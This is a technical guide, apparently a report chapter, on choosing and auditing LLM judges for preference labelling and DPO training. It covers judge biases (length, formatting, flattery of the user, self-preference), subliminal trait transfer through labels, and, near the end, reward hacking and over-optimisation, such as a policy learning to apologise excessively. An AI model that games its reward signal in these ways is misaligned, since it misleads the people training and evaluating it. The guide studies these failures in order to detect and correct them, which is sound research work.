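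Terms of service can rule out a judge model regardless of its accuracy. In 2025 the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini API restricted customers' use of the services to develop competing models. Providers often revise these terms, so a team should read the current version before labeling any data.

Preference labels very likely fall under these restrictions, since a verdict of "1" is output from the service just as an essay would be. The restrictions probably apply even if the policy never copies the judge's sentences, because they concern the development of a competing model, and preference labels plainly contribute to that. It is harder to determine which models compete. A general chat assistant that the team sells to the public probably does. The case is much weaker for an internal tool that sorts insurance claims, but the line is unclear enough that a company should ask a lawyer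 or get the provider's written permission.

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, usually have simpler licence terms. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B under the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and neither licence restricts training on outputs. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also allows it, but anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs must start that model's name with "Llama". This condition can apply widely because many reward models are built on Llama, including the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. A specialised judge's training data can also raise questions. RISE-Judge, for example, was trained partly on judgments from GPT-4o.

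Privacy is another reason to consider open weights. The team has to send an outside service the user's prompt and both answers to get a label. If those prompts contain medical details or a client's unpublished code, the team may need the user's consent or a special contract. The team should also check how long the provider keeps the data and whether it may train on them. In 2025, Google's terms let it use content from the unpaid tier of the Gemini API to improve its products, but not from the paid tier.

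Running the judge in-house avoids this but requires hardware. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, ran each judge of 27 or 30 billion parameters on one A100 data-centre graphics card, and each judge of 70 billion parameters on four.

Open weights also stay the same, whereas a provider can update or retire the model behind an API. An agreement rate measured in March may not hold in September. If the model changes halfway through labeling, the team has in effect used two judges and tested only the first. A team that uses an API should request a dated version where the provider offers one, save every verdict, and rerun the judge on the gold set before each new batch of labels.

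### How many gold pairs to label

The margin of error on an agreement rate depends on the rate p and the number of gold pairs n:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a judge with 75 per cent agreement, this gives:

| Gold pairs | Margin | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 points | 66.5% to 83.5% |
| 200 | 6.0 points | 69.0% to 81.0% |
| 400 | 4.2 points | 70.8% to 79.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 points | 72.3% to 77.7% |

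The team's 300 comparisons would give a margin of error of about 5 points. That is small enough to reject a judge that agrees with people 62 per cent of the time, but too large to tell whether a judge's true rate is 74 or 78 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

Comparing two judges on the same pairs is more efficient, because both face the same easy and hard cases. Suppose one judge has a true agreement rate of 78 per cent and the other 74 per cent, and exactly one of them is right on 15 per cent of pairs. The better judge must then be the one that is right on 9.5 per cent of all pairs, and the weaker one on 5.5 per cent, because these figures add up to 15 and differ by 4. The standard error of the gap is

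√((0.15 − 0.04²) / n) = 0.385 / √n

and the 4-point gap equals two standard errors when n is about 370. With separate gold sets, each judge would need about 910 pairs.

Even 370 pairs is a minimum. If the true gap is exactly two standard errors, the measured gap will fall below that threshold about half the time by chance. The team needs about 730 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

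People don't have to label every pair. When only two verdicts are possible, judges that agree on a pair are either both right or both wrong, so only the pairs where they disagree help determine which judge is more accurate. The team can therefore run both judges on 730 unlabelled pairs and ask people to label only the 110 or so where the verdicts differ. At three minutes each, that takes five and a half hours instead of 36.

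This shortcut shows which judge is better but not how good either one is, so the team still needs a random sample of human-labeled pairs to measure how often each judge agrees with people. The disputed pairs will also tend to be close ones, where people disagree too.

Trying many candidates also inflates the winner's score, because the top scorer is likely to have benefited from luck. Suppose 11 judges all have a true agreement rate of 75 per cent, and any two give different verdicts on 15 per cent of pairs. On 400 gold pairs, the top scorer would be expected to reach about 77 per cent. Trying 11 prompts with one model can inflate the top score in the same way. It is therefore worth keeping some labelled pairs out of the selection and using them once at the end to measure the winner.

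### How high agreement can go

An agreement rate of 75 per cent can be good, because people often disagree with each other too. For the summaries in Lee and colleagues' study, earlier researchers had put the rate of agreement between people at 73 to 77 per cent. The largest PaLM 2 reached 78 per cent, so it looks at least as good as a human annotator.

That comparison makes the judge look somewhat better than it should, because Lee and colleagues measured its agreement on summaries using only pairs where the annotator had expressed high confidence, which removes many of the close calls. A fair comparison must use the same pairs for both agreement rates. The simplest way to do this is to have a second person label about 100 of the gold pairs without seeing the first person's answers.

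A judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose every pair has a better answer, and each person finds it independently with probability a. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement between people = a² + (1 − a)²

If two people agree 75 per cent of the time, each person's labels are right about 85 per cent of the time. A perfect judge would then match one person's labels only about 85 per cent of the time. A judge that matches them 75 per cent of the time is about as accurate as one person, and a judge that matches them 78 per cent of the time is right about 90 per cent of the time.

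The model is crude, since real pairs vary in difficulty and in some neither answer is better, but it gives the team a rough scale. If two people agree on 75 per cent of pairs, a score of 65 per cent is weak, 75 is respectable, and anything much above 85 suggests a mistake, such as including gold labels in the judge's prompt.

If people agree on only 55 or 60 per cent of pairs, changing the judge won't help much. The instructions probably leave too much open, or the answers are too similar to rank. The experts in Wang and colleagues' study at first disagreed on 65 of the 402 items and settled every case by discussion. A small team could do the same and then add its reasons to the judge's prompt.

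### Same agreement, different tastes

Two judges can agree with people equally often and still train different policies. Suppose the gold set has 400 pairs, and people chose the longer answer in half of them. Judge A makes 100 errors, 50 in each direction, so it also chooses the longer answer 200 times. Judge B also makes 100 errors, but in 90 of them it picks a longer answer that people had rejected, so it chooses the longer answer 280 times. Both agree with people on 75 per cent of pairs, but only judge B would consistently push the policy towards longer answers.

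Hou and colleagues found differences of this sort among real judges. They had four open models judge 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, all with citations. Researchers had already chosen between the answers in each pair. Hou and colleagues then used a statistical model to separate the effects of different features. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to an answer's chance of winning when the answer had one standard deviation more of it than the other answer. Figures in brackets could be due to chance.

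| Judge | Varied sources | More citations | Greater length | Unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) | +9.2 |

Skywork-Critic, the only specialised judge of the four, has no measurable length bias, but its aversion to citations is more than three times as strong as people's. A policy trained on its labels might learn to leave sources out. The study doesn't report each judge's agreement rate, so it can't show that equally accurate judges differ this much, but it does show that the choice of judge affects more than the number of errors. These biases are correlations, and another feature of the answers could explain some of them.

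Whether a judge's preference counts as a bias depends on what the users prefer. People favoured longer answers by 21 points in a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, but length made no clear difference in the larger one. The team should therefore compare the judge with people on its own gold set, by counting how often each picks the longer answer, the one with more bullet points or the one with more citations. If people pick the longer answer 55 per cent of the time and the judge picks it 70 per cent of the time, the judge has a length bias for this task.

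Some useful tests of a judge need no preference labels. Spohn and colleagues asked each candidate judge to score an answer from 1 to 10 for following a principle, such as "persuasive", and then to score the same answer for avoiding it. A good judge's two scores should add up to about 11, so if it gives 8 for the principle, it should give about 3 for the opposite. A judge that gives 8 and 7 may be rewarding good writing regardless of what it was asked to score.

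The researchers also checked that the two scores moved in opposite directions across many answers, with a correlation near −1, because a judge that always answered 5 and 6 would pass the sum test without telling any answers apart. They chose GPT-OSS-120B, which did well on both measures and ran faster than the two Qwen models with similar results. A judge that compares pairs can be tested in a similar way by asking it which answer is more concise and then, in a separate call, which is more wordy. It should pick a different answer each time.

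This check catches a judge that ignores the criterion, but not one that consistently misapplies it. For factual or technical tasks, the team can plant errors, as *Time to REFLECT* does. It could take 50 good answers, change one dose, date or line of code in each, and count how often the judge prefers the original. People need to check the edits but don't have to decide which answer is better.

### A small training trial

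In the last step, the team has the two best judges label the same few thousand pairs, then trains one copy of the policy on each judge's labels with identical settings. People then compare the two policies' answers to new prompts without knowing which policy wrote each answer.

The trial is only worth running if the judges disagree reasonably often. If they give the same verdict on 95 per cent of pairs, the two training sets are nearly identical, and the policies will probably be too similar to tell apart. In that case the team may as well choose the cheaper judge or the one with fixed weights.

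The number of human comparisons again limits what the team can learn. To be two standard errors above 50 per cent, a win rate has to reach about 60 per cent with 100 comparisons, or 55 per cent with 400. A small trial can therefore detect a judge whose labels do obvious damage, such as making answers twice as long or removing their sources, but it will often fail to show which of two good judges is better. The trial should also include the untrained policy, since both sets of labels may have made the answers worse.

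## How the judge's biases reach the trained model

A small, consistent bias in the judge's labels is more dangerous than random mistakes, because training can turn it into a behaviour that every user notices. Random mistakes mostly make labelling more expensive.

### Random and repeated errors

Suppose a judge is always right except that it flips its verdict at random on a fraction e of pairs. If one kind of answer deserves to win a share p of comparisons, the labels will show a different share:

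observed share = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

Rearranging gives the distance from an even split:

observed share − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

With a flip rate e of 25 per cent, the factor (1 − 2e) is one half. Answers that should win 60 per cent of comparisons win only 55 per cent, so their lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 5. The sampling error doesn't shrink with it, because near an even split it is about 0.5 / √n for any judge. A 10-point lead equals two standard errors after 100 labels, but a 5-point lead does so only after 400. In general, the team needs 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels as with an error-free judge, which is 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10 per cent, 4 times at 25 and 25 times at 40.

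Most teams can afford four times as many labels at a cent or two each. Random label flips also shrink the score differences that training learns. A pair with a true win rate of 73 per cent shows up at about 62 per cent, which cuts the Bradley-Terry gap from 1 to 0.47. The policy then moves less far from its starting point, though a lower beta can partly compensate.

Collecting more labels does not remove a repeated error. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 55 per cent of the time, the share measured from 100 labels will usually fall between 45 and 65 per cent, and the bias may not show at all. With 10,000 labels, the share will usually fall between 54 and 56 per cent, and the policy learns the bias more reliably.

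In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between judgment errors, where a judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to see which answer is better, and judgment biases, where something irrelevant such as tone sways it. In training, the mistakes to worry about are those with a pattern that the policy can learn, which can include errors of knowledge as well as biases. For example, a judge with the wrong dose for a drug will mark down the right dose every time.

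### How a small lean becomes a large change

The formula for the ideal policy, which the algebra of DPO relies on, shows how far a repeated bias could go. Suppose the judge's verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model, but its score for an answer y includes a small bonus k for every token:

r(y) = quality(y) + k × length(y)

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the same formula for the best policy under any reward and a beta penalty. With the biased score in it, the ideal policy is proportional to

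start(y) × e^((quality(y) + k × length(y)) / beta)

If two answers are equally good but one is 100 tokens longer, quality cancels out and the odds of the longer answer grow by a factor of e^(100k / beta). If k is 0.002 per token, the score gap is 0.2, and the longer answer wins 55 per cent of the labels because sigmoid(0.2) is 0.55. If beta is 0.1, the odds of the longer answer grow by a factor of e^(0.2 / 0.1) = e², or about 7.4.

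| Beta | Growth in the odds of the longer answer | Its share if both answers started out equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 60% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 times | 98% |

At a beta of 1, the policy reproduces the judge's bias toward longer answers exactly, and at lower values it amplifies that bias. A low beta also amplifies the preference for real quality, which is why teams use one. The damage comes from how much extra length can make up for lower quality. With this judge, 300 extra tokens offset a quality gap of 0.6, and an answer better by that much would win about 65 per cent of fair comparisons.

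The formula also gives the change in average length. If the lengths of the starting policy's equally good answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the average rises by s² × k / beta. The rise is 200 tokens when s is 100 tokens but only 50 when s is 50, because the starting policy then writes fewer long answers for training to favour.

All this assumes unlimited labels, training that finds the exact optimum, and a judge that gives the same bonus per token at every length. The last assumption is unrealistic for very long replies to simple questions. Real training runs also stop early and learn from finite data, so the model will often shift less than this. The factor of 7.4 shows how large the effect could be, but it isn't a forecast.

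The warning matters because a 55 per cent lean is hard to detect. On 300 pairs, the margin of error around an even split is nearly 6 points, so even with all its human comparisons, the team could not reliably distinguish this judge from an unbiased one.

### Length and formatting in trained policies

Trained policies pick up a judge's bias toward longer answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote roughly 200 more characters per answer (two or three sentences) than a version trained without them.

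A judge can also prefer shorter answers, and by a wider margin. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write short Chinese essays with fewer of the stock phrases that readers associate with AI. The judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared each pair in both orders, and Qian kept only the pairs with the same winner both times. The shorter answer won in 68 per cent of those pairs.

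The prompts asked for about 300 characters, and the starting model's median answer had 237. DPO on 89 pairs cut the median to 151 characters, and DPO on 240 pairs cut it to 75. The run on 240 pairs also had more training steps, so the extra labels may not be the whole cause, but they didn't remove the bias. An accuracy test hadn't revealed the bias either, since the judge got all 16 pairs with a known answer right before Qian used it.

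The training achieved its aim. Before the collapse, the policy trained on 89 pairs beat the starting model in 83 per cent of blind comparisons, counting ties as half a win, and it stopped repeating itself. However, the same kind of judge decided those comparisons, which covered only eight prompts. This is one small experiment by one researcher, but it is useful because the bias appears in both the labels and the policy.

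Geng and colleagues also ran an experiment without a judge, which isolates DPO's effect. They paired answers that had three bold section headings with answers that had two, and always marked the answer with three as chosen. The model they trained, Llama 3.2 3B, wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
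| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |
| Copying the answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |

With 81 headings per answer, the model was turning nearly every word into a heading, and nothing like this appeared in the training data. Copying pulled the model towards three headings, whereas DPO only trained it to favour more headings, with no upper limit. Judge labels are never this uniform, so a real policy should drift much less. But a judge that favours bullet points in close calls still pushes the policy towards using more of them, though less strongly.

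### Human labels lean the same way

Paying people to label the pairs would not remove the length problem. *BA-DPO* (2026) used DPO to train models on the human annotators' labels in MultiPref, a public preference dataset. The trained models' answers were longer than the starting model's by 96 tokens at 0.5 billion parameters and 68 tokens at 8 billion. The 200 extra characters from training on GPT-4o's labels are about 50 tokens, at roughly four characters per token. The models and prompts differ too much for a fair comparison, but judges can hardly be the only cause of longer answers.

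MultiPref also allows a fairer comparison, because people and a judge labelled the same pairs. Each of its roughly 10,000 pairs has labels from two experts, two other annotators and GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured how strongly each group's choices went with various traits. On their scale, 1 means the labeller always picks the answer with more of the trait, 0 means no connection, and −1 means always picking the answer with less.

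| Trait | Experts | Other annotators | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More formal language | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.17 |

If one answer in every pair were longer, a strength of 0.31 would mean picking it about 66 per cent of the time, and 0.38 would mean 69 per cent. So people share most of this judge's preference for length, and the non-experts share nearly all of it. Some of that preference may not be a bias, since longer answers sometimes contain more useful content. The judge differs more from both groups of people on formatting and formality.

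Even the gap of three or four points from the experts could matter at a low beta. It amounts to about 0.16 in Bradley-Terry score. Under the idealised formula with a beta of 0.1, training on the judge's labels would make the odds of the wordier answer about five times higher than training on the experts' labels. The effect in real training may not be close to that large.

The gap between judges and people was probably larger before GPT-4 Turbo, which dates from 2024. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with human choices between whole conversations. GPT-4 mostly agreed when people had chosen the longer conversation, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. People in that dataset also favoured length, so GPT-4 was exaggerating a preference they already had.

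Newer judges may no longer favor longer answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padded answers with extra words and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, while five language models from 2026 penalized it. All five often switched to the worse answer when the better one was padded. A team that subtracts points for length out of habit could therefore be correcting a bias its judge doesn't have.

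Human labels also pass on a preference for flattery, but people and judge models are harder to compare on this bias. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively. Zhou and colleagues measured how far judge models favour agreement with the user, with results between 8 and 50 per cent on a test described below, but they did not give people the same test.

### What tests of judges add

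For most other biases, the studies tested only the judge. Their results show which biases the labels are likely to have, and the formula suggests that a policy could learn them, but none of the studies trained a policy to check.

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges for 12 biases. They took pairs of answers for which a human preference was known and had a model edit them so that the worse answer gained an irrelevant attraction, such as extra length or a confident tone, and the better one lost it. For gender and race, they added a phrase such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better answer. They then measured the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the edit. The five judges below were about equally accurate on the unedited pairs.

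| Judge | Accuracy | Length | Formatting | Agreeing with the user | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 8.1% | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 22.5% | 17.6% | 9.2% | 8.9% | 13.7% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 14.8% | 18.9% | 25.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 83.0% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 13.7% | 15.2% | 21.1% |
| RewardBench 2's Llama reward model (8B) | 83.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% | 19.8% | 32.5% | 39.3% |

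The two reward models at the bottom are almost equally accurate, but across all the biases that apply to them, one lost 11 per cent of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23 per cent. Hou and colleagues' comparison of judges' preferences did not include this check on accuracy.

These models are all at least a year old. Lukassen and colleagues cover more recent ones and find progress on only some biases. The order of the answers hardly affects the judgments of the 2026 language models, but emotional tone affects them about as much as it did their predecessors'. Typed decision models, a cheap new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option and writes no text, have the same weakness. When the better answer was given a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical one's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 per cent.

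The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone might not be the only cause. If tone is a major cause, a policy trained on such labels could come out rather cold, which would be a bigger problem for a bereavement service than for a tax helpline.

Every judge in this study had instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, but these instructions were evidently not enough to make the judges fair.

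#### Self-preference

Measuring whether a judge favours its own answers is hard because a strong model's answers may be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, therefore compared only answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal. They counted how often a judge picked its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it picked a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. This subtraction removes the effect of a general preference for some style.

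Of the 20 judges, 8 favoured their own answers, 9 favoured other models' answers and 3 were close to neutral. In pairs scored as equal, LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 43 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 42 per cent. More capable models weren't reliably fairer. The scores came from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose own biases may have affected which pairs counted as equal. The test also had only 100 questions.

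In preference training, self-preference matters mainly when the pairs mix answers from different models. If the policy wrote both answers, neither is the judge's own, as Saito and colleagues pointed out in 2023. If a team instead pairs its policy's answers with the judge model's, the judge may mark its own answer as chosen because it wrote it, or as rejected if it is one of the judges biased against their own writing. A policy that has already learned to write by copying the judge model is an intermediate case, since some of its answers will resemble the judge's more than others. The same favouritism can inflate test scores when the judge later grades the policy, a problem called preference leakage.

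#### Social and cultural leanings

The gender and race columns in the table are the hardest to interpret, although they look alarming, especially for the reward models. An answer about decimals that opens with "I am a woman" is odd, so a judge might mark it down for the oddness. Zhou and colleagues did not test a neutral phrase for comparison.

Lukassen and colleagues attached a note about an assistant's identity, such as "refugee" or "female", and separately a neutral note that it was a software engineer. With typed decision models, the identity notes changed no more verdicts than the neutral one. These notes described the assistant and were not part of its answer, so the design differs from the one behind the table, but the result is a good reason not to read the table as a direct measure of prejudice. It also doesn't show that the judges are unbiased, because social bias in real text mostly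 works through names, dialect and subject matter, which neither test covers.

Judges' biases on values are even less well understood. Findeis and colleagues found that annotators in PRISM, a dataset of conversations on controversial topics, preferred more polite and less casual language than Chatbot Arena's voters did. Using a single judge replaces these varied preferences with one set. The formula treats a slant on religion or family life exactly like a bonus for length, so a small, consistent slant could grow in the same way. This is an inference from theory, and testing it would require a trained policy. A team whose users come mostly from one country would do well to include some culturally loaded prompts in its gold set and have local people label them.

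### Traits with no visible trace

The biases described so far all involve features that a reader could see in the answers. Two studies from 2026 examine whether a judge can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the policy and one as the judge. The policy had no special instructions and wrote five short lists of numbers for each prompt. The researchers then ran every list through the judge twice, once after telling it that it loved cats (or lions, or pandas) and once with a neutral instruction, and recorded the probability it assigned to the list each time. They labeled the list whose probability rose most under the animal instruction as the chosen answer and the one whose probability rose least as the rejected answer.

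The researchers trained the policy with DPO on up to 30,000 such pairs, then asked it for its favourite animal in 50 multiple-choice questions. As a control, they trained a second policy on the same pairs with the labels swapped. The first policy gave the target animal a higher probability than the control did on 82 per cent of questions for cats and 96 per cent for lions. For pandas the figure was 52 per cent, no better than chance. A second round of DPO made the difference smaller for all three animals, but repeating the process with plain fine-tuning made it larger.

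Labels on lists of numbers can transmit a preference, but this method of choosing pairs is very different from ordinary judging. Subtracting the neutral probability removes nearly everything except the animal, and no team would deliberately label its data that way. When Magistrali and colleagues had the judge name the better list in words, the effect was weak and inconsistent. With an ordinary Qwen model under the cat instruction, the normal policy did not beat its swapped counterpart on any question, so any effect was in the wrong direction. A judge with a more deeply trained bias did better on lions and pandas but still failed on cats.

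Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same question with reinforcement learning, using the judge's full score. Their students were Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, which wrote either invented words or lists of decimals. The judge was the student's own base model, instructed or fine-tuned to prefer a particular animal. Its score for a text was again the log-probability it assigned to that text. Kim and Choi trained the students with GRPO, which compared eight attempts at each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

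Training of this kind shifts a student for many reasons unrelated to animals. Kim and Choi therefore trained each student twice from the same starting point, using judges that preferred different animals, and measured only the difference between the two runs. They tested 48 settings, covering every combination of two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of text and six pairs of animals.

The experiments established transfer in 17 of the 48 settings, always in the direction of the judge's preference. Giving both runs the same averaged score removed the transfer in the two settings where this was tried, which is good evidence that the difference between the judges caused it. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent, and by about 18 per cent at most. The student's freely written answers changed in only two settings,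 and those changes were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. With decimals, naming an animal in the instruction made the judge favour somewhat larger or smaller numbers. Because the student and judge were versions of the same model, reinforcing the texts the judge favoured sometimes shifted the student's own associations slightly in the same direction.

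That explanation fits the most reassuring result, which is that Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of 46 settings with a judge from the other model family. They also detected none in 16 tests with larger 8-billion-parameter judges, some from the student's own family. They could still have missed a small effect. But a team that uses a much stronger judge from another family and reads its verdicts as text is working under very different conditions from those in which anyone has shown transfer. The concern is greater for a team that uses a copy of the policy as the judge and the judge's probabilities as the reward.

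A preference for animals is harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the test with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Some of these traits also affected the students, and in Qwen the judge's preference for harshness changed how the student described its own style. The choices implied by the student's probabilities shifted by at most one percentage point, and in two of the twelve settings the student ended up further from the judge's trait. The practical risk looks small at present, but nobody could find such a trait by reading the training data.

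### Auditing the labels

Most biases show up in the preference labels, so a team can look for them before training. *Feedback Forensics*, a tool published by Findeis and colleagues, uses a model to mark which answer in each pair has more of a given trait, then measures how often the labels favor that answer. It comes with a list of traits and can also search for new ones. A short script can measure length and count headings and bullet points without a model.

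As with the gold set, the team should compare the judge's labels with people's labels. If the judge's labels correlate with verbosity at 0.38 and people's labels at only 0.10 on the same pairs, the team has a reason to act. With 300 human comparisons, it should look for gaps of that size and ignore small ones.

An audit finds only correlations, and the model that labels the traits can itself be biased. Findeis and colleagues used Gemini to label traits and found a slight effect when it labeled answers from Gemini models, too small to change their conclusions.

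### Correcting the labels or the training

Suppose the audit shows that the judge picks the longer answer in 70 per cent of 10,000 pairs, while people pick it in 55 per cent. The team can rebalance the data by keeping all 3,000 pairs in which the shorter answer won and a random 3,667 of the 7,000 in which the longer one won, which brings the share down to 55 per cent. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) describes a similar split by length for training reward models. Aiming for 55 rather than 50 per cent preserves whatever people value in the longer answers.

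Rebalancing changes the mix of labels but doesn't correct any of them. In the one direct test, Qian found that balancing lengths across the whole dataset didn't stop answers from shrinking. When the data was restricted to pairs whose answers were within 30 characters of each other in length, the median answer still fell to between 121 and 170 characters, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Qian attributes this to the judge favoring a colloquial style, which tends to be brief, so training the model on that style also shortened its answers.

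Length-controlled scoring goes after the bonus itself. The team fits k to the judge's labels and again to the human ones, using

log-odds that the longer answer wins = k × difference in length

and then takes the excess off the judge's verdicts. If the judge's k is 0.002 per token higher than people's, a soft label of 0.60 for an answer 100 tokens longer becomes 0.55. The weak point is the human figure. If the answers in a pair typically differ by 100 tokens, 300 comparisons fix people's k only to within about 0.0023, which is more than the whole correction. So this works for gross biases and not for subtle ones.

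Several methods control length through the training loss instead, with mixed results. R-DPO adds a length term to DPO. In *BA-DPO*'s experiments, it removed 77 to 89 per cent of the growth in length but left policies that favoured the shorter answer. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), where training ran for several rounds, R-DPO cut the average length only from 1,709 to 1,613, and a plain length penalty cut it to 1,689.

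SimPO, another variant of DPO, averages the policy's log-probabilities over an answer's tokens, so an answer gains nothing just by being longer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) recommends SimPO for length problems. SimPO can remove a length effect that comes from the loss, but it doesn't change the judge's labels.

Reducing one bias may increase another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the trained model also began to express more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, while its multiple-choice scores held steady. Neither change appeared without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. Presumably, once longer answers lost points, confident wording became an easier way to gain them. The researchers then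 reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found that none had reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution.

As a gentler fix, Qian added a term to the DPO loss that rewards the policy for giving the chosen answer a high probability. At a weight of 0.1, this brought the median answer length back up to between 156 and 213 characters and kept most of the improvement in style. At 0.3, the answers were longer still, but the improvement in style disappeared.

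Another reason to use judges from several model families is that their biases might cancel. This should work for biases that differ between families, such as self-preference, and perhaps for hidden traits, given Kim and Choi's results, but it can't remove a preference that all the judges share. In Hou and colleagues' comparison, three of the four judges favoured longer answers by almost the same amount, so averaging those three would have changed very little. Lukassen and colleagues also found that typed decision models and ordinary language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. A mixed panel is worth using mainly when the audit shows that its members have different biases.

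To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5 per cent on average among judges with a strong bias.

Since no correction is dependable, the team should measure the trained model as well as the labels. It can record the length, formatting and tone of the starting model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, and decide in advance how much change it will accept. It can also add a few prompts in which the user states something false, to see whether training has made the model more likely to agree. Qian set similar limits on length and style, and three of the five training runs broke them before anyone had to compare answers.

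## What happens when the policy is trained hard against the judge

Early in training, the judge's score and the real quality of the answers usually rise together. With enough training, the score often keeps rising while quality levels off or falls. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes it as a frequent result of training against a fixed reward model.

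The length formula in the previous section deals with a bias that the judge already shows on ordinary answers. Over-optimisation can also involve judging mistakes that no earlier test revealed, because training keeps producing new kinds of answer and reinforces any that score well. The risk depends on how the team uses the judge.

| Use of the judge | What the policy can exploit | When labels go out of date | Judge calls |
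|---|---|---|---|
| Label a fixed set once | Patterns in the labels, and errors in any reward model trained on them | As soon as the policy's answers change | 20,000 for 10,000 pairs in both orders |
| Relabel fresh answers in rounds | The same, until the next round | During each round | 60,000 for three such rounds |
| Score every answer during training | Any weakness in the judge itself | Never, because every score is new | About 10,000 in a small run, over a million in a large one |

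### Labelling once

With DPO, the judge never scores new answers from the policy, so the policy can't learn by trial and error which answers the judge overrates, but it can still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports this in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts using DPO and two similar methods at seven values of beta. As the policies moved further from the starting model, their win rates rose and then fell. Policies with a low beta often peaked after a quarter of the data. The smallest model over-optimised most, and correcting for length didn't fix the problem.

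One explanation is the DPO loss itself. It depends only on the two answers in each pair, so it can fall even while both answers become less likely. The probability they lose has to go to other answers, which nobody has labelled.

If the team instead trains a reward model on the labels and then uses it for reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score answers unlike any it learned from. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores, so the policy apologised more and more, and training collapsed.

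Labelling once is still the cheapest option. Lee and colleagues point out that the judge finishes labelling before reinforcement learning begins, so a team can use a larger judge than it could run throughout training.

### Relabelling in rounds

One remedy for out-of-date labels is to stop training, label some of the policy's new answers and train again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of human labellers, labelled new answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on those labels, then used it to train the policy.

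Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and the gains flattened after the third round. The best results came from pooling the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time. Policies that continued from where the previous round ended often failed to recover once they had over-optimised. A team should therefore keep the original model and the labels from every round.

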